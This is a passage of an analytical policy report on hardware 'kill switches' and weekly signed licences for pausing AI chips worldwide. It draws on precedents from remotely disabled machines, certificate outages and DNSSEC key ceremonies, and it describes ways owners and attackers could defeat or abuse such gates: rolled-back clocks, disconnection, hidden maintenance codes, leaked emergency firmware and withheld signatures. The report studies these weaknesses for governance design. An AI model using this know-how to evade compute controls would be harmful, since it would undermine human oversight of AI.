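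The method raises an alarm only after somebody has diverted a chip, and it cannot disconnect the chip, according to ynet's account of the study. This is its most important limitation for a soft pause. The limitation is acceptable for export enforcement, where an alarm can start an investigation and deter the next smuggler. In a pause, 16,000 chips reported in the wrong country would keep running after the alarm.

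#### The requirement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence service to verify the identity and location of their chips. The checks are for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. The service had been largely voluntary until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

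Nvidia said more than 100,000 chips were covered and that the number was rising. The estimated number of smuggled chips is over four times as large. The requirement also leaves out American cloud companies and foreign firms that buy chips for their own use. Since the program only reads data, Nvidia would have to enforce the requirement by means such as contracts or refusing to sell a company more chips.

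The announcement is relevant to Buterin's proposal because it shows a chipmaker imposing a condition on owners after the sale. Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, has told a class of customers to run its software and prove facts about their machines to a government. Many of those customers presumably already own large numbers of its chips. Nvidia would be demanding far more of them if it added a licence check by firmware update, but it would deliver the update through the same relationship.

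### From reporting a location to refusing to run

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines verification as obtaining information that shows with high confidence whether somebody has broken export controls. A location check fits this definition. A heartbeat licence is a means of enforcement, and the chip can enforce it even if nobody knows its location.

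If an owner disconnects a chip from the network, the location service receives no reply, and an investigator has to work out whether the chip has failed, is in storage or has crossed a border. The chip keeps computing while disconnected, whereas a gated chip would stop.

Nvidia's location check and a licence system both use a signed identity, a secure way to update firmware and regular contact with an outside server. The location check does not need the licence system's permanent week counter, repeated check during operation or stopping routine. It also carries much less risk for the owner, who loses sight of the chips for a while if Nvidia's monitoring service fails but loses the use of them if a licence system fails for long enough.

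Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2025 that making chips refuse to start without a licence would be much harder than locating them. Petrie's design suggests that the software for a crude version need not be complicated. Most of the difficulty comes from owners' incentives to remove it and the harm of stopping an honest customer by mistake. American lawmakers have so far kept location and licensing separate. According to a passage quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, the bill that Foster co-sponsors must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Foster has announced a separate licensing bill for next year.

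### Adding the gate to chips already sold

Petrie's firmware design could in principle work on any chip with secure boot, rollback protection and protected memory. The H100 qualifies if it has enough spare fuses, and Blackwell and Vera Rubin probably qualify too.

The number of spare fuses also limits how quickly a pause could take effect. With 100 spare fuses, a chip meant to last five years needs licences of at least 18 days, so a pause could take as long as 18 days to stop the chip, even without a grace period.

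#### Installing and confirming the update

The order of the steps matters. Nvidia would first write firmware that includes the licence check and have outsiders test it. Nvidia would then sign the firmware, as would the three signers if the scheme gave them that power. The owner would install it and restart the chip. The chip would then permanently raise its minimum firmware version and set its counter to the current week.

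An inspector could confirm this remotely through attestation, provided that the chip's report includes the minimum version stored in the chip. Otherwise an owner could install the new firmware, pass the check and go back to the old version. Petrie was not sure that current reports include this value, and suggested adding a field for it. Inspectors should also repeat the check without notice, since a chip that passes in March may have different firmware in June.

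In the existing system, Nvidia supplies both the reference values and the server that compares them. The bodies running an international scheme would want their own inspectors to do the comparison, using reference values from firmware the inspectors had examined. Otherwise they would have to take Nvidia's word that a pass meant the gate was present.

Owners would install the update if refusing left them worse off. The incentives Petrie suggested, such as a warranty condition, would mostly affect companies that plan to buy more chips. Nvidia could also make new versions of its software require the new firmware. This would pressure developers who need the latest tools, but a company content to run an existing model for two years could keep its old software and ignore the update.

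#### Isolated sites and owners who refuse

Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. Staff could carry in the update and the weekly signatures on a memory stick. They could also bring in an inspector's nonce and take out the signed report, so attestation would still work. The location check would not, because the time a person takes to carry a file does not show how far away the chips are. Inspectors would have to visit these sites, and many may belong to militaries and intelligence agencies, which are the least likely to admit visitors.

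Most of these measures would not work on smuggled chips, because their owners have no warranty to protect and cannot openly buy replacements, so they would lose nothing by refusing. If the world had ten million AI chips of equal power, 450,000 smuggled ones would be 4.5% of the total, and a pause could cut computing power by at most 95.5% even if every other owner complied. That is also 28 times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3, though the smuggled ones presumably have many different owners.

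The largest possible cut in the world's compute is the product of three shares: the share of compute that comes from participating chipmakers, the share of that compute on chips that can take the update, and the share of those chips whose owners install it. The figures below are invented to show how quickly the total falls.

| Compute from makers who take part | Of that, on chips able to take the update | Of that, with the update installed | Largest possible cut |
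|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 84% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99% |

If one chipmaker does not take part, a retrofit can fall short even when the others carry it out well. In the second row, near-perfect installation by nine-tenths of the industry still does not reach the bottom of Buterin's range. Retrofitting only Nvidia's chips would therefore not produce a soft pause as he defines it, though it could slow most of the companies that depend on those chips.

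### How close the chips are in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no major AI chip is known to stop working when a weekly licence lapses. The H100 is the closest documented candidate for adding this feature, and newer Nvidia chips are probably at least as suitable. By Petrie's 2024 estimates, a basic licence check might take months to write and perhaps a year to roll out if Nvidia cooperated. More than two years later, nobody has publicly shown even a proof of concept.

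Such a gate would probably restrain companies that install it and fear discovery. It would offer weak protection against idle chips running on old signatures, because a firmware update cannot add a protected clock. It would not bind Google or Amazon without some outside control of their firmware keys, or Huawei without Beijing's agreement. A worldwide cut of 90–99% is therefore years away. A demonstration on a few hundred H100s could happen in 2027 and would show how much spare protected memory they have and whether a chip can stop in the middle of a large job and resume without damage.

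## Records of equipment disabled from a distance

A demonstration on a few hundred H100s would test the hardware, but not how people behave once they can stop machines that others own. The best evidence of that behavior comes from other equipment. Companies have disabled harvesters, cars and solar equipment that they had already sold or financed, and in June 2026 an AI company switched off two of its models for every customer.

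### Machines that stop on command

In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that May that the thieves had driven some of them to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, but could not start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed contact of the dealer, believed the thieves had found consultants in Russia to help bypass the lock, and said they could still sell the machines for parts. It is unclear how long the lock held.

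The lock worked because the machines could still receive a command. If the thieves had first removed the wireless equipment, the harvesters might have kept working. A data centre is much easier to disconnect than a harvester being moved by truck.

American car lenders routinely use the same kind of control. A starter-interrupt device lets a lender stop a car from starting when the borrower misses a payment. The New York Times reported in September 2014 that about two million vehicles had one. A mother in Las Vegas who was three days behind on her payments could not drive her sick daughter to hospital.

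The command doesn't always come from the lender. In 2010, according to Wired, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to get into its system and disabled the cars of more than 100 customers or set off their horns. The dealership first suspected mechanical faults, and the trouble stopped after about five days, when it reset its staff passwords. A signer's staff could cause much more harm with far less effort, since delaying one signature would be enough under a 3-of-3 rule. Splitting a signer's key among several employees would make it harder for one of them to issue a licence secretly, but it would also let more people block a licence.

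Some starter-interrupt devices work much like a heartbeat licence. The borrower receives a code after each payment and types it into a keypad, and without a new code the car will not start. Lenders can also issue emergency codes that allow about a day of driving. During a soft pause, people would surely ask for similar exceptions, for example to keep a hospital's systems running. But under Buterin's all-or-nothing rule, the signers could not issue an emergency code for the hospital alone.

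### Machines that stop without a signal

Some equipment stops because of a rule already in its software. The Polish regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie sent its Impuls trains to an independent workshop, SPS, for major servicing. SPS followed the manual from the manufacturer, Newag, but in 2022 several trains could not move afterwards. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, who copied and analysed the software from the trains' control computers.

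In December 2023 the researchers reported that the software disabled a train if it had stood still for a set number of days at certain coordinates, which matched the sites of independent workshops. They also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the cab that released the lock. The lock had kept trains out of service for months and left the railway short of vehicles. Newag denied installing the lock, suggested that others had tampered with the software, and sued SPS and the researchers.

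This case is the closest to the danger that a chipmaker could add an exception to firmware that otherwise treats all chips alike. The railway owned the trains but learned what their software did only because a competitor of the manufacturer paid for an investigation. AI chips would be harder to investigate, because outsiders may be unable to copy the firmware in readable form. The three signers would need to get the source code before a scheme began and check it for hidden releases as carefully as for hidden locks. An owner could use a forgotten maintenance code to lift the gate, much as SPS used the button presses.

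Solar inverters, which convert the current from panels into the kind homes use, are a less certain case. In November 2024, owners in the United States and elsewhere found that inverters made by the Chinese company Deye had stopped working. Some displayed a message that they were not allowed in that country. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that someone in China had disabled the inverters and that the incident had led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. Reuters could not establish how many inverters had stopped, and it is unclear whether they received a command over the internet or applied a rule about where they could operate.

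Households and small businesses lost the use of equipment they had paid for, apparently because of a dispute over who could sell it where. A chipmaker also sells different products in different countries, so it could have the same motive, and it could use its own firmware to disable chips.

### Controls that nobody has used

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, could disable them remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Unnamed sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. The machines cost around €200 million each, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is their largest user. Neither company commented.

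Besides a remote switch, ASML has power over its machines because they need frequent maintenance and spare parts that only it can supply. Without these, they would gradually stop working. This dependence works like a permission that has to be renewed, but it takes effect more slowly. An AI chip can run for years without service from its maker, so a signature requirement has to create the dependence artificially.

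The customer's interests also differ. TSMC's chairman said in 2022 that an invasion would make its factories inoperable, so the company presumably sees a use for a switch that would deter an invader. Data centre owners would not benefit as directly from a pause, which would stop machines they still owned.

Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested whether manufacturers could control its electric buses remotely. It took a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into an underground mine, where outside signals could not interfere. In the autumn of 2025 it announced that the Yutong bus's manufacturer could reach its battery and power controls over a mobile network for updates and diagnosis, and so could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not be updated remotely in this way. Yutong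 said that it complied with the law and used vehicle data for maintenance and improvement. Ruter found no sign that anybody had used the access to stop a bus.

Removing the bus's SIM card would have cut off the manufacturer's remote access, a weakness that a heartbeat licence avoids. The manufacturer could have stopped the bus without a special kill switch, because its ordinary update channel reached the power controls. Chipmakers also deliver firmware updates, but owners of AI chips normally choose when to install them.

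### Two AI models switched off for everyone

The most recent case involved a service, not a machine. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

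Fable 5 was days old and open to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of users. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government acted after Amazon found what officials regarded as a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor software flaws and that other public models could find them too. It also wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

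Anthropic's statement calls the complete shutdown the "net effect" of the order but does not explain why a narrower one was not possible. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* attributes this to the need to verify every user's nationality. A law article on Mondaq similarly explains that Anthropic had no way to separate American users from others.

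Asking each customer for a passport would not have been enough, because many people use the models through other companies' software, which sends requests to Anthropic automatically. National Law Review points out that the rules could also cover these indirect uses, including a foreign employee's use of an American company's internal tool. Anthropic might know which company sent a request but not who typed it.

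The shutdown also involved Amazon's cloud division, which confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, which cites Reuters.

Both models stayed off for everyone for about two weeks. The government then let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce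 Secretary that Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes from Reuters.

### A selective order and a switch that could not select

The government meant its order to stop foreigners from using the models, but Americans, including companies, lost them too. The government therefore could not confine the harm to other countries. This gives some support to Buterin's idea that control over everyone at once would restrain those who hold it. The harm to Americans may have hastened the reversal, though published accounts attribute the reversal to talks and Anthropic's promises.

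Officials gave the order despite that cost. They may not have realised that it would affect everyone, or they may have accepted this. If signers or governments misjudge the effects of a decision in the same way, an all-or-nothing gate would make the mistake more harmful.

Anthropic's inability to choose who kept access also lasted only two weeks. It had always been able to turn individual accounts on and off, but it lacked information about the people using them. Once the government approved a list of organisations, selective access was easy. Signers who control only a weekly signature would have no list of accounts to use. During a long pause, governments would instead press the chipmakers for firmware that exempts hospitals, power grids or armies, and each exemption would seem reasonable on its own.

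If a government sent a similar order to one of Buterin's signers, telling it to license only the chips in that government's own country, the signer could only sign for everyone or refuse. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two signers could renew the licence without that signer, and the order would have no effect. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a refusal would stop every chip, including those in the country that gave the order. A legal dispute between one government and one signer could therefore pause chips worldwide without anyone having decided to do so.

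Anthropic could switch off its models quickly because customers reach them over the internet and never possess them. Devices in a customer's own building are harder to switch off, according to Mondaq, because the provider needs a connection to the device and has to rely on the user not disabling the mechanism. A gate in a chip has to work under the same conditions.

The shutdown also left the chips running. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or to a competitor, and the same servers could do other work. A soft pause would remove most of these alternatives at once. It would also last at least 19 times as long, so the June 2026 shutdown is weak evidence of whether governments and customers would tolerate a year-long pause.

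### Who held the control

| Case | What stops the equipment or service | Who controls it | Use and duration | Who lost out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery from Ukraine | A command to stop | Apparently the maker or dealer | Used in 2022, duration unclear | Thieves |
| Cars bought on credit | A command to stop or a missing code | The lender | Used routinely, until payment | Borrowers |
| Polish trains | A rule in the software | Newag, according to the researchers; it denies this | Months, until researchers released the lock | A railway, its passengers and a rival workshop |
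| Solar inverters | A command or a rule in the software | The maker | Used in 2024, duration unclear | Owners and a rival supplier |
| Lithography machines | A command to stop, reportedly | ASML | Never, as far as is known | Nobody so far |
| Norwegian buses | Access through software updates | Yutong, in theory | Never, as far as is known | Nobody so far |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The provider stops answering | Anthropic, under a government order | 19 days, or about two weeks for some users of Mythos 5 | Customers worldwide |

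Only two of these need a repeated signal to keep working: the cars that require a code after each payment and, in effect, the Claude models, since the provider must answer every request. Owners cannot defeat this kind of control just by disconnecting, though a mechanic can still remove the device from a car. The car codes are the better precedent for a gated chip because the borrower has the machine, but each code works for one car, as in offline licensing. None of the cases involves a single signal that keeps a whole class of privately owned machines running.

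No case in the table required several independent parties to agree. The Claude shutdown came closest. A customer who used Fable 5 through Amazon needed the government to allow it, Anthropic to provide it and Amazon to pass it on. This resembled a 3-of-3 rule, since any one of them could end the service. However, the government could give orders to both companies, so it took only one decision to stop the models and one to bring them back.

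The signers would be more independent if no government could direct all three. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a government that wanted to keep the chips running during a pause would have to control all three signers.

### How outsiders and owners responded

Every control that people actually used was meant to be selective. The targets were thieves, late payers, a rival's customers, buyers in the wrong country or people of the wrong nationality. The holders of these controls had something to gain from choosing whom to stop, and the Claude order became general only because singling people out was impractical. People who design a control that applies to everyone should therefore expect governments and companies to ask for a version that lets them choose whom to stop.

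Outsiders often discovered these controls themselves or learned of them when they were used. A competitor's researchers found the train lock, a buyer found the access to the buses, and inverter owners saw a message on a screen. The rules for a gated chip would be public from the start, so owners would avoid that kind of surprise and have years to prepare.

Chip owners who wanted to bypass the signature requirement would probably prepare much as people did in these cases. The harvester thieves reportedly looked for consultants, and SPS hired researchers. Removing a starter-interrupt device takes a mechanic, and disconnecting the bus takes a person with access to its SIM card. Whether or not the harvester locks held, they had to resist only a few thieves with little time. A company with thousands of gated chips and a strong reason to run them would be far more capable of defeating a lock than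 a car borrower.

Lenders and tractor makers can accept that people will keep defeating a small number of locks, because each one frees a single machine. Defeated locks would be a bigger problem during a pause, because one group could use all its unlocked chips on the same AI model.

The loss of trust is harder to measure. Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and work on safeguards to keep the buses under its own control. In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted to bar Chinese companies from remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations. The vote came around the time of the inverter incident but was not a response to it. After the Claude shutdown, Mondaq advised British businesses to treat a switch-off as a foreseeable risk, limit AI in critical processes, consider older models and prepare to change suppliers.

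If buyers of gated chips followed similar advice, they would keep some older, ungated hardware in reserve. If every owner held 10% of its computing capacity this way, the largest possible cut would be 90%, the bottom of Buterin's range. A precaution that seems sensible for each business would then leave no margin for faulty gates or cheating.

### No documented case for AI chips

As of early December 2026, no chipmaker is publicly documented to have remotely disabled AI chips already in service. Sharma (2026) wrote in *'Kill switch'*, an opinion column published on 22 November, that there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had done so over an export violation. The column is not a systematic search, but recent news about smuggled Nvidia chips is consistent with its claim.

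Nvidia had strong reasons to use a switch in those cases if it had one. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes a Bloomberg investigation that found a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips in a Shanghai data centre, where American rules prohibit them without a licence. Reporters found the rack by looking up a serial number from loan documents in a public warranty database. The owner had used the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The article does not mention any attempt to switch it off, or any fear of one on the lender's part.

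On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He did not believe that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under federal investigation, had diverted the computers. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in the summer of 2025, but such a listing does not affect chips a customer already has.

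This is consistent with, but does not prove, Nvidia's statement that its chips contain no kill switches, which Chinese regulators have questioned. A chipmaker might disable a few chips quietly, and the owner of a smuggled rack would have little reason to complain in public. Disabling thousands of chips that customers had bought legally would be much harder to conceal.

Buterin's signature requirement would not have helped Nvidia here either, because the same weekly signature would keep both a legal rack in Singapore and a smuggled one in Shanghai running. A government that mainly wants to stop smuggled chips would need offline licensing instead.

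## Records of outages caused by expired or missing authorization

Gated chips could also stop because a signer accidentally failed to sign. Many other systems have stopped because a certificate, licence or key had expired or was unavailable.

### Certificates that ran out

A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party, and it has an end date. At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. The software failed, and O2's data services went down. According to Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the British regulator's decision on the case, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives a figure of 32 million, which seems to include customers of other brands that use the network. Tech Monitor (2018) reported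 that the same fault hit companies in an estimated 11 countries.

O2 assembled its incident team within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took around 12 hours. Engineers then restored services in stages, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network. Ericsson had written the certificate into the program and had not told O2. O2's acceptance tests did not cover such certificates. Ofcom concluded that O2 had not broken its obligations.

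Mozilla had a similar failure on 4 May 2019, even though its staff knew the expiry date in advance. Its Firefox browser loads only signed add-ons, and nearly all of the roughly 15,000 available depended on one certificate. When that certificate expired, most add-ons stopped working for millions of users. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that Mozilla had already generated a replacement but had not foreseen the effects of the expiry. Mozilla had earlier switched off one kind of expiry check, which left staff confused about whether another kind was still active. Its testers had never run the browser with the date set in the future, according to *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (Mozilla, 2019).

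The repair was slow partly because Mozilla protected its most important key by keeping it offline in a hardware security module. *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that an engineer had to drive to it. The team then issued several wrong certificates, each of which took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began sending out the fix in under nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. It did not reach people behind certain corporate proxies or those who had turned off the research feature that Mozilla used to deliver it.

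Each copy of Firefox rechecks its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the failure spread over a day. This limited the damage because it gave Mozilla time to tell browsers that had not yet rechecked to skip the check.

Expiry dates in hardware can be forgotten too. In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast, a small device that plays video on a television, stopped accepting connections when a ten-year certificate expired. Google sent out a fix within days.

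A weekly licence would avoid some of these outages, because people seldom forget a task they do 52 times a year. The organisations that set the rules for website certificates took a similar view in April 2025, when they voted to cut the certificates' maximum life in steps from 398 days to 47, partly to push companies into automating renewal. But the firmware around the gate could still contain a certificate or a date that nobody remembers.

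The week counter could also fail. If chips stored the week in a single byte, which can count only to 255, the counter would return to zero at week 256, a little under five years after the scheme began, and every gated chip would stop in the same hour. GPS counts weeks in ten bits, so its counter returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. When that happened on 6 April 2019, New York City's wireless network, which carried data for traffic lights and police equipment, went down for more than a week.

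### Licence checks that failed

On 12 August 2008, companies using a new version of VMware's server software could not start virtual machines, the simulated computers on which many of their services ran. VMware had left in an expiry date from its test versions. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, and VMware issued a patch within about a day. Until then, some administrators got round the check by setting their servers' clocks back. The owner of a chip that needs regular signatures could do the same if the chip's clock were not protected.

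A year earlier, Microsoft's servers wrongly rejected valid copies of Windows for about 19 hours because staff had put test software on live machines. Fewer than 12,000 computers were affected, and some of those running Windows Vista lost features. Microsoft said that if the servers had gone down instead, Windows would have treated every copy as genuine. That rule makes a server outage almost harmless, but a chip that needs regular signatures cannot use it, because the chip has to stop when signatures stop arriving.

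### A 78-minute mistake and six days of repairs

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 best shows what happens when machines fail together, although it did not involve authorization. At 04:09 UTC, the security company sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

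Many of the computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to visit them one by one and delete a file by hand, often after looking up a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike had reversed its error in little over an hour. It reported that about 97% of the affected installations were back on 25 July, six days after the error.

Gated chips should recover faster, because a single new signature would restart all of them. This works only if a stopped chip can still load a licence, as a chip slowed to 1% speed could. If a firmware flaw made chips hang when they read a licence, their owners would have to repair them one machine at a time, as CrowdStrike's customers did.

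### The signing ceremonies for the internet's root key

The closest working example of several people signing on a schedule is in the security of the domain name system (DNS), which turns names like example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers, and checks on those signatures all trace back to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate IANA.

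About four times a year, people gather at a secure site in California or Virginia and use the DNS root key to sign working keys, which in turn sign the top-level DNS records for the next three months. Each site has seven trusted community representatives, volunteers from different countries, and normally at least three must attend to activate the module that holds the key. They follow a published script while cameras stream every step, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020* by Kim Davies, who runs these operations at IANA.

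The 40th ceremony was due in California on 12 February 2020. The day before, staff who had come to upgrade the lock on a safe could not open it. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, slowed by defences in the lock that the drilling had triggered. The ceremony took place four days late, which was the first delay in ten years according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

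Users did not notice the postponement, because the ceremony was to sign keys for April to June and had been scheduled seven weeks before they were needed. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), the Virginia site, a complete replica, could have hosted it instead. The schedule still leaves about the same margin, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the ceremony for the first quarter of 2027 on 12 November 2026, 50 days before the quarter begins.

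#### Signing through a pandemic

Two months after the safe jammed, the representatives could not travel. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record a warning that without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July and cause widespread name lookup failures. The board approved four options in order of preference, with a date or condition for moving to the next. The last was to stop signing and ask operators worldwide to switch off the checks, which the board thought would probably cause outages anyway.

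ICANN used the third option. Four of the seven representatives mailed their safe-deposit keys in tamper-evident bags to staff in Los Angeles, then watched by video as the staff used them. The staff produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three. ICANN's cryptographic key manager announced a similar ceremony for February 2021, also covering nine months (Pavez, 2020).

ICANN had spread the representatives around the world to make it harder for them to conspire. Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". To keep the system running, ICANN had to bring together credentials that it normally kept apart.

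If Buterin's signers published nine months of licences at once, a pause would take up to nine months to begin. ICANN stored its extra signatures and handed them over each quarter. Each signer could similarly sign, say, eight weeks ahead, lock the licences in its own safe and publish one a week. A broken signing machine would then cause no outage, and the signer could still stop issuing licences by refusing to open the safe. Anyone who robbed all three safes would gain eight weeks of computing during a pause.

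#### Changing the root key

ICANN replaced the DNS root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. It had published the new key on 11 January 2025, so operators had 21 months to install it. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large disruption, but one administrator reported that some older Linux servers could no longer look up signed names and that email had piled up. The owner of an Asus router reported that its firmware contained only the old key.

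A gated chip that had spent those 21 months in a warehouse would have the same problem. Designers could prevent chips from missing a key change by fixing the public key in the circuit, but then the signers could never change it. Such a key might also need to last longer than the signing hardware. Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN abandoned a root key it had created in 2023 because the manufacturer of the device that held it was ending support.

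### Cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, held an online election under a 3-of-3 rule. Three trustees each held part of a key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could ever learn the result. The rule prevented two trustees from conspiring to count the votes without the third, and heise online's *WTF* suggests that the association had considered such collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The association held the election again, and NDTV's *World's top crypto experts lose key to their own election* reports that it now requires two of the three keys.

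The trustees were among the people best qualified to look after a key, and an honest mistake still caused a failure. An association can repeat an election, but if the public keys were fixed in the chips and one signer permanently lost its key under a 3-of-3 rule, every gated chip in the world would stop for good. Under a 2-of-3 rule the chips would keep running, but both remaining signers would have to sign every week from then on.

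### How often three signers would miss a week

Suppose each signer independently has a 0.1% chance of missing any given week, or about one miss every 19 years. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chips get a licence only if all three sign. The chance of that happening 52 weeks in a row is 0.999 to the power of 156, or about 86%, so the chips would stop by accident in about 14% of years, or roughly once every six or seven years.

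Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chips stop only if two signers miss the same week. Each of the three possible pairs has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, so the risk is about three in a million per week, or about 0.02% over 52 weeks.

A one-week grace period brings the 3-of-3 rule close to that figure, because the chips then stop only after two missing licences in a row. Each licence has a 0.3% chance of going missing, so the chance of missing two in a row is 0.3% times 0.3%, or nine in a million. Over a year, that is about 0.05%.

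| Rule | Grace period | Chance of an accidental stop in a year | Longest time from last signature to stop | Signers who must refuse to cause a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | None | about 14% | 7 days | One |
| 3-of-3 | One week | about 0.05% | 14 days | One |
| 2-of-3 | None | about 0.02% | 7 days | Two |

The last two columns show the drawbacks of making the chips more reliable. A grace period doubles the stop delay if the signers sign at the start of each week. The 2-of-3 rule keeps the delay short, but a single signer that sees a danger can no longer stop the chips alone. With three signers, the number needed to issue a licence and the number needed to block one always add up to four, so requiring more signers to block a licence means requiring fewer to issue it.

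Daily signing would be riskier at the same rate of mistakes. Three signers would produce 1,095 signatures a year, and under a 3-of-3 rule with no grace period, the chips would stop at least once in about two years out of three.

The 0.1% figure is also hard to meet. One of the first 40 root key ceremonies missed its date, a rate of 2.5%, although the organisers had seven weeks in hand and could accept a short delay. If each signer missed 2.5% of weeks, the chips would stop at least once in 98% of years under a plain 3-of-3 rule, in about 23% with a week's grace, and in about 9% under a 2-of-3 rule. A machine that signs automatically would miss far fewer dates than a ceremony, but its signatures would involve little decision by an international body.

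### When signers fail together

All of these figures assume that signers fail independently of one another and that a failure one week doesn't make a failure the next week more likely. The second assumption can easily be wrong, because a destroyed machine or lost key keeps causing failures until somebody replaces it. If one missed licence in ten led to a second miss because the cause persisted, the 3-of-3 rule with grace would fail in about 1.5% of years, 30 times the rate from the simple calculation.

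The first assumption, that signers fail independently, is even weaker. The pandemic simultaneously stopped representatives in Mauritius, Russia, Spain, Tanzania and Uruguay from travelling. If a single event disabled two of the three signers for a month once every 50 years on average, a 2-of-3 rule would fail in about 2% of years instead of 0.02%, and a one-week grace period would not help.

A war might cut off two signers' cities or lead their host governments to take over the signing equipment. Sanctions could have a similar effect, since an international body relies on banks, cloud companies and staff visas. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. If three signers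 used American cloud services, one US government decision could affect them all.

A faulty software update could also disable all three signers overnight if they all bought the same signing machine. Even a very security-conscious organisation can have such an accident. In November 2026 the secret internal network of the US National Security Agency went down during an update to fix software flaws, ETV Bharat (2026) reported. The agency temporarily closed its headquarters to all but essential staff.

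Signers would be more independent if they had different equipment, suppliers and host countries. Bodies with little in common would also be more likely to disagree about whether to sign.

### Attackers who want the chips to stop

Under a 3-of-3 rule, an attacker could stop the world's AI chips by keeping just one signer from signing for about a week, while unauthorized computing would require obtaining all three private keys. Destroying a key would do more lasting damage than stealing it, and Petrie lists deletion of the licensing keys as an attack that could disable chips permanently.

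A criminal gang could use an outage to demand a ransom from a signer or from the data centres, and a government whose chips mostly don't need signatures could disable its rivals' chips while losing little itself. According to The Indian Express (2026), people have long worried that hackers might take over kill switches in other technology, and a sudden shutdown of AI systems might open the way to cyberattacks.

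Criminals already use ordinary control functions against owners. In October 2026 attackers put refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets into defrost mode and kept them there, and some reportedly caught fire, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Defrosting is a normal function, and the attackers seem to have needed little more than access to the controls. Withholding a signer's licence would also be a normal function of the gate.

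An attacker could also force an outage to weaken the signature check. With thousands of customers offline, the chipmaker would be under heavy pressure to release emergency firmware that skips the check, much as Mozilla told browsers to stop rechecking add-ons. An attacker who kept a copy could install it during a real pause, unless rollback protection had since blocked that version. The chipmaker should therefore never sign such firmware, and the signers need a repair plan that works without it.

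### What a sudden halt would do

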